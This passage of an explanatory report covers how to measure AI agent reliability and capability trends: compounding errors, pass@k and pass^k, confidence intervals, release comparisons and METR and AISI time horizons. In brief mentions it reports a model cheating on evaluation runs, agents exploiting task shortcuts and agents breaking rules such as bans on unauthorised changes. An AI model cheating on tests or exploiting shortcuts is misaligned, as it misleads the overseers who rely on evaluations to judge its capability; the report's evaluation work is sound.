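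Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the analysis pointed to a rising hazard. Results from the newer release were less consistent, and none of its ten strongest models showed a clearly rising hazard when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The method assumes, among other things, that long and short tasks contain the same mixture of easy and hard cases. Zhao also notes that the results would look the same if difficulty for the agent grew faster than the time a person needs. A constant hazard therefore remains a useful rule of thumb, but nobody has established whether the true hazard rises or falls.

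### When the same task gets longer

A more direct approach is to lengthen one task while keeping the difficulty of each step the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning. They gave the model a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

The models in this experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, it would have had an 86% chance.

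The researchers then tested whether mistakes lead to more mistakes. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though each turn was scored separately. Making the model larger reduced the harm from a long but correct history, but not from a history full of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

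This effect cannot explain the first mistake in a run, because the history contains no errors until then. It matters in tasks where an agent can still reach the goal after a mistake. A model with this weakness does worse just after a mistake, when it needs to do better than usual to recover.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions that models could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models failed beyond about six. With it, GPT-5 could do 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the compounding formula held exactly, GPT-5 would have got 99.99% of the individual additions right and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would account for a fivefold difference in length. These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than attacking a network, where an agent has many possible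 actions at each step. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long practical work.

### Recovery and clustered failures

The compounding formula holds only if every mistake ends the task. In practice, an agent may type a wrong command, read the error message and try again. If it fails a step with probability 1 − *p* but repairs the failure with probability *r*, its overall success rate for that step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

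An agent that gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt and cannot recover from mistakes finishes 3% of 32-step runs. If it repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 95% and it finishes 19% of runs. If it repairs 80% of them, it finishes 52%, and if it repairs 90%, it finishes 72%. Better recovery alone can therefore produce every improvement in the earlier table, although each repair uses some of the token budget. A benchmark that scores only the first attempt at each step would show no improvement.

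Failures can also cluster in particular runs. Suppose an agent misunderstands the network at the start of one run in ten and then fails every step, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. It succeeds at 90% of steps on average and finishes 90% of its runs, while the formula predicts it would finish only 3%. An evaluator who knows only the average success rate per step cannot distinguish this agent from one whose failures are independent.

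Retrying a task helps less when an agent's runs on it tend to all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian, whose work Zhao cites, found this all-or-nothing pattern in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data. They calculated that it would appear in about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent whose runs are independent benefits from retrying, but an agent that always succeeds at one task in five and always fails at the rest will complete no more tasks with ten attempts at each than with one.

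Steps also differ in how much they matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) applies this idea to text, citing an estimate that only about 9% of tokens are key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge. If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, reliability falls more slowly than the formula predicts. A long attack could work the same way. An agent with a 99.9% chance of success on each of 29 routine steps and an 80% chance on each of three hard ones finishes about 50% of its runs. Adding 32 routine steps doubles the length but lowers the completion rate only to about 48%.

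### A single step the model cannot do

In the most extreme case, the agent always fails one step, so it never finishes the task. If it succeeds at each of the other 31 steps 99% of the time, its average success rate per step is about 96%, for which the formula would give a completion rate of 26%. Making the other 31 steps perfect would not help. But if a new release succeeds at the blocked step half the time, the completion rate rises from 0 to about 37%, while the average success rate per step rises by less than two percentage points.

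A developer could reach nearly the same result by improving the agent at every step. In a second hypothetical agent, the chance of success at each step rises from 0.90 to 0.97, and completion rises from 3% to 38%. The two new releases have almost identical completion rates, so an evaluator needs a record of where each run stopped in order to tell them apart. The table shows the expected results of 100 runs of each release if the first agent's obstacle is step 20.

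| | Obstacle at step 20, old release | Obstacle at step 20, new release | General improvement, old release | General improvement, new release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach step 20 | 83 | 83 | 14 | 56 |
| Runs that pass step 20 | 0 | 41 | 12 | 54 |
| Runs that finish | 0 | 37 | 3 | 38 |
| Average steps completed | 17 | 22 | 9 | 20 |

When a release removes one obstacle, the same number of runs reach the difficult step as before, but more pass it and continue to later steps. When a release improves the model generally, more runs get through every step. The most useful figure for each step is its pass rate, the share of runs reaching the step that pass it. In the first case, the pass rate rises from 0 to about 50% at step 20 and stays at 99% at every other step. In the second, it rises from 90% to 97% at every step.

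The average number of completed steps is a poor substitute for these records because it depends on where the obstacle is. If the old release were stuck at step 2, it would complete only one step on average, and an evaluator might expect years of gradual progress when the release lacked only one skill.

Ten runs may be too few to draw such conclusions. In the second example, only one or two of ten old runs would reach step 20. If they failed there, the evaluator might mistake bad luck for an obstacle. The evaluator also cannot tell from the records whether a second obstacle lies beyond the first, since no run has got that far. In a network with several routes to the goal, runs may not pass through the same steps.

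A tester can address the first two problems by completing step 20 for the old release and starting its runs at step 21. The agent should finish about 89% of these runs if step 20 was the only obstacle, but only about 28% if it succeeds at just 90% of steps in general. Baherwani and colleagues did something similar inside their small models when they gave an early copy the attention patterns it had not yet learned. Runs that begin at step 21 do not count as end-to-end completion, but they can show how close the old release was to finishing by itself.

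## How to compare two releases task by task

The evaluator first has to establish that the new release does better than the old one. This requires several runs of both releases on every task, because an average score cannot show whether a gain came from familiar tasks or new ones. The evaluator can then use records of where runs stop to explain why the new release finishes a task.

### Running the comparison

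Suppose a firm that tests clients' networks is deciding whether to switch from one release of a model to the next. It could build practice tasks from its past jobs and keep them private so that no developer can train on the answers. Some should be tasks that no earlier model has solved. Otherwise the tasks can't show whether the new release can do anything earlier models couldn't, and its score may barely change, as happened with ZeroPath's first benchmark. A person should first solve each task that no model has solved, to confirm that a solution exists.

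Some faults in tasks appear only once agents are good enough to run into them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents reproduce published research from its code and data. Once agents neared the maximum score, the researchers read the logs and found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut. The firm should therefore read successful runs as well as failed ones, and correct or drop any faulty task for both releases.

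Both releases need the same instructions, harness, starting state and token budget, because small differences can change the results. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports such effects on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop and web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61% of the tasks in all three of its runs, but 56% when two of the three runs had cosmetic changes to the environment. For an agent using GPT-5, rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 45% to 58%. An evaluator who improved the instructions between releases could easily mistake such a gain for progress in the model. Rerunning the old release is safer than reusing its published score.

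*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends five runs per task and excludes those that failed because of the test equipment, such as when the account ran out of credit. The firm should apply the same rule to both releases and report how many runs it excluded. It should also check what caused each equipment failure, since an agent that crashes its own test machine has arguably failed the task.

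For every run, the firm should record the last step reached, any false reports and every human intervention, including what the person told the agent. False reports matter because a scanner can find more real flaws simply by flagging more code. Runs with a substantive hint belong in a separate column, as in the dental clinic example. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends that testers record how severe the errors were and how often the agent recovered, without combining these measures into one score. It recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

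### The chance of one success and the chance of five

Very small differences can send two runs of the same agent in different directions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In two runs of one model on the same task, the text was identical for 93 tokens before the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. The researchers had turned off random sampling, but small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change a word.

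If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* runs (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the probability that all *k* runs succeed (pass^k) is *p*ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k score is the average of that value over its tasks.

Pass@k comes from research on generating code, where an automatic test can pick out the attempt that works. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that translates informal descriptions of programs into code. The system's first translation worked 25.6% of the time, but a search that could compile up to 100 candidates succeeded 44.7% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credits Kulal and colleagues with the measure and uses it to test Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, which solved 28.8% of 164 problems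 with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k runs of a task. The measure suits customer service, where a company cannot retry a refund and keep the best result. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had solved every task 61% of the time, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

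The true value of *p* is unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate both measures from *c* successes in *n* runs. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* runs out of *a*, the estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Pass@*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success, and pass^*k* is the share that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of five runs, nine of the ten possible pairs contain at least one success and three contain two, so pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%.

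Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed rate *c*/*n* into the simpler formulas gives a biased estimate of pass@k. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* estimates pass^k this way, which has the same problem and would make agents look more dependable than they are. If an agent solves a task half the time, the true chance of five successes in a row is about 3%, but this method applied to five runs gives 11% on average.

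### Reach and dependability

The following example has 20 tasks. The old model solves eight of them 90% of the time and four of them half the time, and it never solves the other eight. Model A is better at the tasks the old model solved. Model B is no better at those but solves four that the old model never solved. The first four rows give the success rate per run.

| | Old model | Model A | Model B |
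|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks the old model usually solves | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 tasks it solves half the time | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 4 tasks it never solves | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4 other tasks it never solves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 46% | 59% | 59% |
| pass^5 | 24% | 55% | 27% |
| pass@5 | 59% | 60% | 79% |

An evaluator can see where a higher average comes from by adding up the changes separately for tasks the old model sometimes solved and tasks it never solved, then dividing each sum by the total number of tasks. The first result is the gain in dependability, and the second is the gain in reach. For Model A, the first eight tasks add 8 × 0.10 / 20, or 4 percentage points, and the next four add 4 × 0.45 / 20, or 9 points, so its whole gain of 13 points is in dependability. Model B also gains 13 points, but they all come from four tasks the old model never solved (4 × 0.65 / 20),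 so its whole gain is in reach.

Pass^5 and pass@5 confirm the difference. Model A would solve more than half of the tasks five times in a row, about twice as many as either of the other models. But someone who can easily retry and recognise a success would solve almost as many tasks with the old model as with Model A. For that person, Model A mainly saves time and tokens, while only Model B makes new work possible.

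Both could still count as qualitative improvements. Model B solves four tasks for the first time, and Model A rarely fails at four tasks that used to fail half the time. Model A's gain on the first eight tasks is better described as quantitative, although a user who cannot tolerate one failure in ten might disagree.

In both sums, gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. If Model B solved the four new tasks but its success rate on the first eight fell from 0.90 to 0.575, its average would be 46%, the same as the old model's. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing had changed. The firm should therefore list the tasks where the success rate fell as well as those where it rose.

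### What a few runs can show

The true success rates are known in the example, but a real evaluator has perhaps five or ten runs per task, and many true rates could have produced the same result. The exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) gives a range of plausible rates. If evaluators repeated the set of runs many times and computed the interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

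| Result | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

If an agent fails all ten runs of a task, the upper limit on its success rate is the rate at which ten failures in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that an agent is dependable, because one that fails a quarter of its runs would still produce them about 3% of the time.

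"Never solved" therefore means "not solved in *k* runs". Chen and colleagues give three sample problems that Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. An evaluator who ran Codex ten times on each problem would have about a 16% chance of seeing no success on the second and a 95% chance on the third. Even a hundred runs would probably not solve the third.

Many evaluations instead use a standard formula based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula works badly in small samples. After ten failures in ten runs, it gives a margin of error of zero, as if the model were certain never to succeed. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The exact interval, by contrast, is somewhat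 too wide. They prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, whose upper limit after ten failures in ten runs is 28%, compared with 31% for the exact interval. Either the exact or the Wilson interval is enough to prevent the worst misreadings.

Comparing two releases is harder because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose the old release solves a task in 3 of 10 runs and the new one in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, called the p-value, that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance if both releases were equally good. Here it is about 0.37, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If both releases kept the same success rates over 30 runs each, the p-value would fall to about 0.04.

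A high p-value does not show that the releases are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates from the results. If the old release scores 3 of 10 and the new one 6 of 10, the method gives about a 90% chance that the new release is better. The firm might reasonably switch on this evidence if switching is cheap, but it should not announce that the success rate has doubled.

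First solves need similar care. If the old release fails all ten runs of a task and the new one succeeds in three of ten, the p-value is about 0.21. With five successes, it would be about 0.03.

### Combining evidence from many tasks

Changes in the same direction on several tasks are more convincing than a change on one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. They use McNemar's test to compare the number of tasks that become consistently solved, *b*, with the number that stop being so, *c*. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), so tasks solved consistently by both releases or by neither do not affect it. Comparing the releases on the same tasks also avoids mistaking a difference in task difficulty for a difference between models.

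With five runs per task, Model A would typically gain about six consistently solved tasks and lose none. An exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.03. Model B would usually show no clear gain, because it has only a 12% chance of solving one of its new tasks five times in a row. To detect which new tasks Model B can sometimes solve, the evaluator should count tasks solved at least once. Model B would then usually gain four tasks and lose none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.125. Eight unsolved tasks are therefore too few for this test, which also ignores how often Model B solved each one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task and can therefore detect a rise from one success in three runs to two.

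The evaluator should sort the tasks using one batch of the old model's runs, then compare the new release with a fresh batch of the old model's runs. Using the same batch for both can make the gains look larger than they are. Suppose the old model solves each of eight hard tasks 10% of the time. In five runs per task, it would fail every time on about five of the tasks, and the evaluator would label these "never solved". In another five runs per task, the same model would solve about two of those five at least once, so it would seem able to solve new tasks even though it had not changed.

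Average scores also vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on all 500 tasks, and each agent's highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. They calculated that an evaluator would typically need two full passes through the benchmark with each agent to detect a true gain of five points, nine passes for a gain of two, and 36 for a gain of one. Many announced improvements of two or three points are based on a single pass, so they may be due to chance.

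These numbers do not apply to small task sets, which are noisier. In the 20-task example, with one run per task, the measured difference between the old model and Model B would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, nearly as large as the true gain of 13. Five runs per task would reduce the standard deviation to under 5 points.

Reporting only each model's best run makes a comparison more misleading. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, the Opus and Qwen models both reached a best score of 0.80, but Qwen scored 0.10 in another run. A reader who saw only the best scores would think the two were equally good at the task.

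### Does reliability keep up with accuracy?

The finding by Rabanser and colleagues that reliability has risen less than accuracy rests on more than the consistency of outcomes described earlier. Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar amounts of time and money.
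- **Robustness** is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change or when someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability** covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. A third measure combines the two.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how much harm results.

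Their overall score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, but barely on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended assistant tasks. Newer models' confidence matched their success rates more closely, and they broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

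A model's consistency can also fall because it has started to solve harder tasks. In the 20-task example, Rabanser and colleagues' formula for outcome consistency gives the old model 0.66, Model A 0.96 and Model B 0.47. Model B is at least as good as the old model on every task, but it scores lower because it sometimes solves four tasks that the old model always failed. Some of the lag that Rabanser and colleagues found may have the same cause. A firm that wants to know whether a new release has become less dependable at existing work should compare pass^k on the tasks the old model could already do.

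*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, notes that neither pass@k nor pass^k distinguishes an agent whose answers vary from one that gives the same wrong answer every time. It therefore also reports how often all runs agree, whether or not they are right. Engineers have a much better chance of finding the cause of a mistake if they see it in every run.

Nadgir and colleagues later found accuracy and consistency rising together. They used some of the same measures on a corrected, 39-task version of CORE-Bench, running agents based on five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five times each. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the agents succeeded in 93% of runs on average, and an agent that succeeds almost every time can't be very inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would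 make an agent consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The agents' successes were still hard to predict. When Nadgir and colleagues asked the agents how confident they were, the average answer was 32%. No agent's answers distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance, so a firm could not have used them to decide which results to check.

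On harder tasks, there is still a wide gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably. The GPT-5 agent on OSWorld solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly two tasks in five, a single run could therefore have recorded either a success or a failure.

The gap also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analyses and groups the tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, change course or stop. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either in all three runs or in none. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of the "go ahead" tasks at least once in three attempts but only 31% all three times. It failed all 18 "change course" tasks on every attempt.

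## Task length as a measure, and how to tell a jump from a trend

Almost every new model is better than the last, so comparing two releases doesn't show whether an improvement was unusually large. To find that out, evaluators need to measure many generations of models on one scale, including models whose abilities differ too much for any ordinary benchmark to suit them all. They most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

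### From human timings to a horizon

METR developed the method, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds, and the longest takes 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers defined each task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. They estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

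They then ran each model about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure looks for the *h* and β that best match the results. With natural logarithms, the formula can be rewritten as odds:

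*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1. Its odds of completing a 30-minute task are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The table compares this agent with one whose horizon is twice as long.

| Time a person needs | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 89% |
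| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |

The horizon doubles here, but no success rate rises by more than 17 percentage points, and the better agent still fails most eight-hour tasks.

The steepness of the curve matters as much as its midpoint. If β were 0.5, an agent with the same two-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of seven and a half minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the constant-hazard model predicts a factor of about three.

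A horizon also cannot show whether an agent consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator has to compare releases task by task to find out whether a longer horizon came from completing new tasks or from completing the same tasks more reliably.

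### What the human timings can and cannot support

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a two-hour job for a contractor would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

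Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the people who set the times were a small, biased sample. These are good reasons to distrust the claim that a model can do "two hours of work", but weaker reasons to distrust the trend. If every timing were three times too long, every horizon would also be three times too long, and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks, such as those in a changing environment, but had improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

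The measured trend may be wrong if the error differs between short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, using its annotators' time estimates. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on these tasks, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same period. One likely reason is that the annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. This would have made the weaker models' horizons too short, so later progress looked faster than it was.

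### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% success horizon doubled every 204 days, so the ratio between the two horizons stayed about the same.

METR suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but had few recent models to go on. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, concluded from the update that the time horizons of recent models had been doubling about every three and a half months.

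AISI applies METR's method to security tasks. It reports the 80% horizon and limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. Human experts have timed over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so it did not depend on a single release.

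The eight-month figure in AISI's trends report covers models from early 2023 onwards and is based on expert estimates of task length. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Some of the difference probably comes from leaving out the slower early years, so the two figures don't show that progress nearly doubled in speed over that winter.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, produced a separate series with the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus also found faster growth in recent years, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

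| Series | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 50% horizon | Mainly software | 2019 to 2025 | 6.8 months |
| METR's data, 80% horizon, as calculated by AISI | Mainly software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| AISI, trends report, 50% horizon | Security | From early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, 80% horizon | Security | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, full series | Security | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
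| Lyptus, recent models | Security | From 2024 | 5.7 months |

The series differ much less on the speed of progress than on the level reached. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about three hours on security tasks with a budget of two million tokens, whereas METR put it at about twelve hours on its own tasks.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. AISI counted these gains among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, but said it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

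### When a model solves the longest tasks

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent starts to fail at four-hour tasks and fails nearly all eight-hour ones, the results locate the midpoint fairly well. If it almost never fails, they show only that the midpoint lies beyond the longest task.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of six ten-hour tasks and succeeds in all 30 runs. If β is 1 and the runs are independent, the chance of this is about 6% for an agent with a 100-hour horizon, 74% with a 1,000-hour horizon, and 97% with a 10,000-hour horizon. The perfect score is therefore evidence against a horizon much below 100 hours, but it sets no upper limit.

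AISI's newest results came close to this. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the token limit. AISI keeps the limit partly because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But the limit also makes the horizon depend partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens.

METR reached the same ceiling and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for that series. Its estimates were already imprecise below that level. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact.

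*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another LessWrong post, criticises METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was plainly better. The overlap makes the comparison look less certain than it is, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If METR happened to choose easy ones, every horizon would be too long, but the order of the models and the slope of the trend could still be right. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon. This reasoning is weakest for the most capable models. A few unusually easy long tasks would lengthen their horizons much more than those of models that fail such tasks anyway, and so could bend the end of the trend upwards.

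Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to write and time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubted that colleagues could create software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of 2026. Agents had already written imperfect versions of a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

In November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimated would take people far longer than the original tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.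 AISI's blog posts up to late October 2026 include no newer horizon estimate for security tasks.

Some measurements will remain uncertain even with more tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which it cheated.

### Testing for a break

To find out whether a new model has broken from a trend, an evaluator should fit the trend without that model, predict its result with an interval, and only then compare the prediction with the measurement.

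Suppose five releases came out four months apart and had horizons of 15, 40, 50, 140 and 220 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons gives a doubling time of 4.2 months and predicts a horizon of about 7.5 hours for a sixth release four months later. The 95% prediction interval is wide, from about 3 to 20 hours, because there are only five releases and they do not lie exactly on the line. A horizon of 12 hours would be nearly three months ahead of the trend but still within the interval, so it would not establish a break. A horizon of 30 hours would be much harder to explain as ordinary variation.

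Including the sixth release in the fit would make it look more ordinary than it was, because a 12-hour result would pull the line towards it and shorten the doubling time to 3.8 months. The simple interval also assumes that the evaluator knows the sixth release's horizon exactly. If that horizon's own interval runs from 15 to 200 hours, the measurement is consistent with the old trend, however high the central estimate. The evaluator doesn't need an upper limit to identify a break, because a break requires only that the lowest plausible horizon lies above the prediction.

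Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above METR's long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, and results from later models confirmed that horizons had begun to grow faster. In AISI's series, two successive models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, lie above the trend, which is better evidence than one would be. But their long horizons depend on the same six tasks. If those tasks happen to suit language models, both horizons are too high for the same reason, and the second model adds little evidence.

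### One jump or a faster trend?

Even a clear break from the trend leaves future growth uncertain, because it could be a one-time jump or the start of faster growth. Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months and a new model is suddenly two doublings above the trend. If growth then continues at the old rate, later models will stay eight months ahead of the old trend. If horizons instead began doubling every two months, without a sudden jump, the lead would start at zero, reach eight months by the end of the eighth month, and keep growing. An evaluator who tested only one model, eight months after the change, would measure the same horizon in both cases.

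Researchers have faced this problem with Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data, including unreleased models. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, scores on an index that Anthropic uses rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no change in the rate afterwards. Adding the unreleased models makes a faster rate the better explanation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

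METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before the change may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Do several measures agree?

A sudden improvement across all tasks should show up in a broad index. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, a period that includes the release of GPT-6 Astra. A 17% difference between two versions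 of an index is weak evidence of a break in the trend.

When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's 80% horizons, the doubling time also changed little, falling from 4.2 to 4 months. METR's page of horizons, whose latest listed update is from May 2026, lists GPT-5.5 among recent models that have no horizon, so it cannot be used to check AISI's result for that model.

Security skills may have improved faster than others, in which case an average over many benchmarks would hide most of the jump. AISI's 80% threshold may also have contributed. In the earlier example, raising β from 0.5 to 1 lifts the 80% horizon from 7.5 to 30 minutes, or two doublings, while the 50% horizon stays at two hours. A model that had mainly become more consistent could therefore show a jump on AISI's measure and only an ordinary gain on others.

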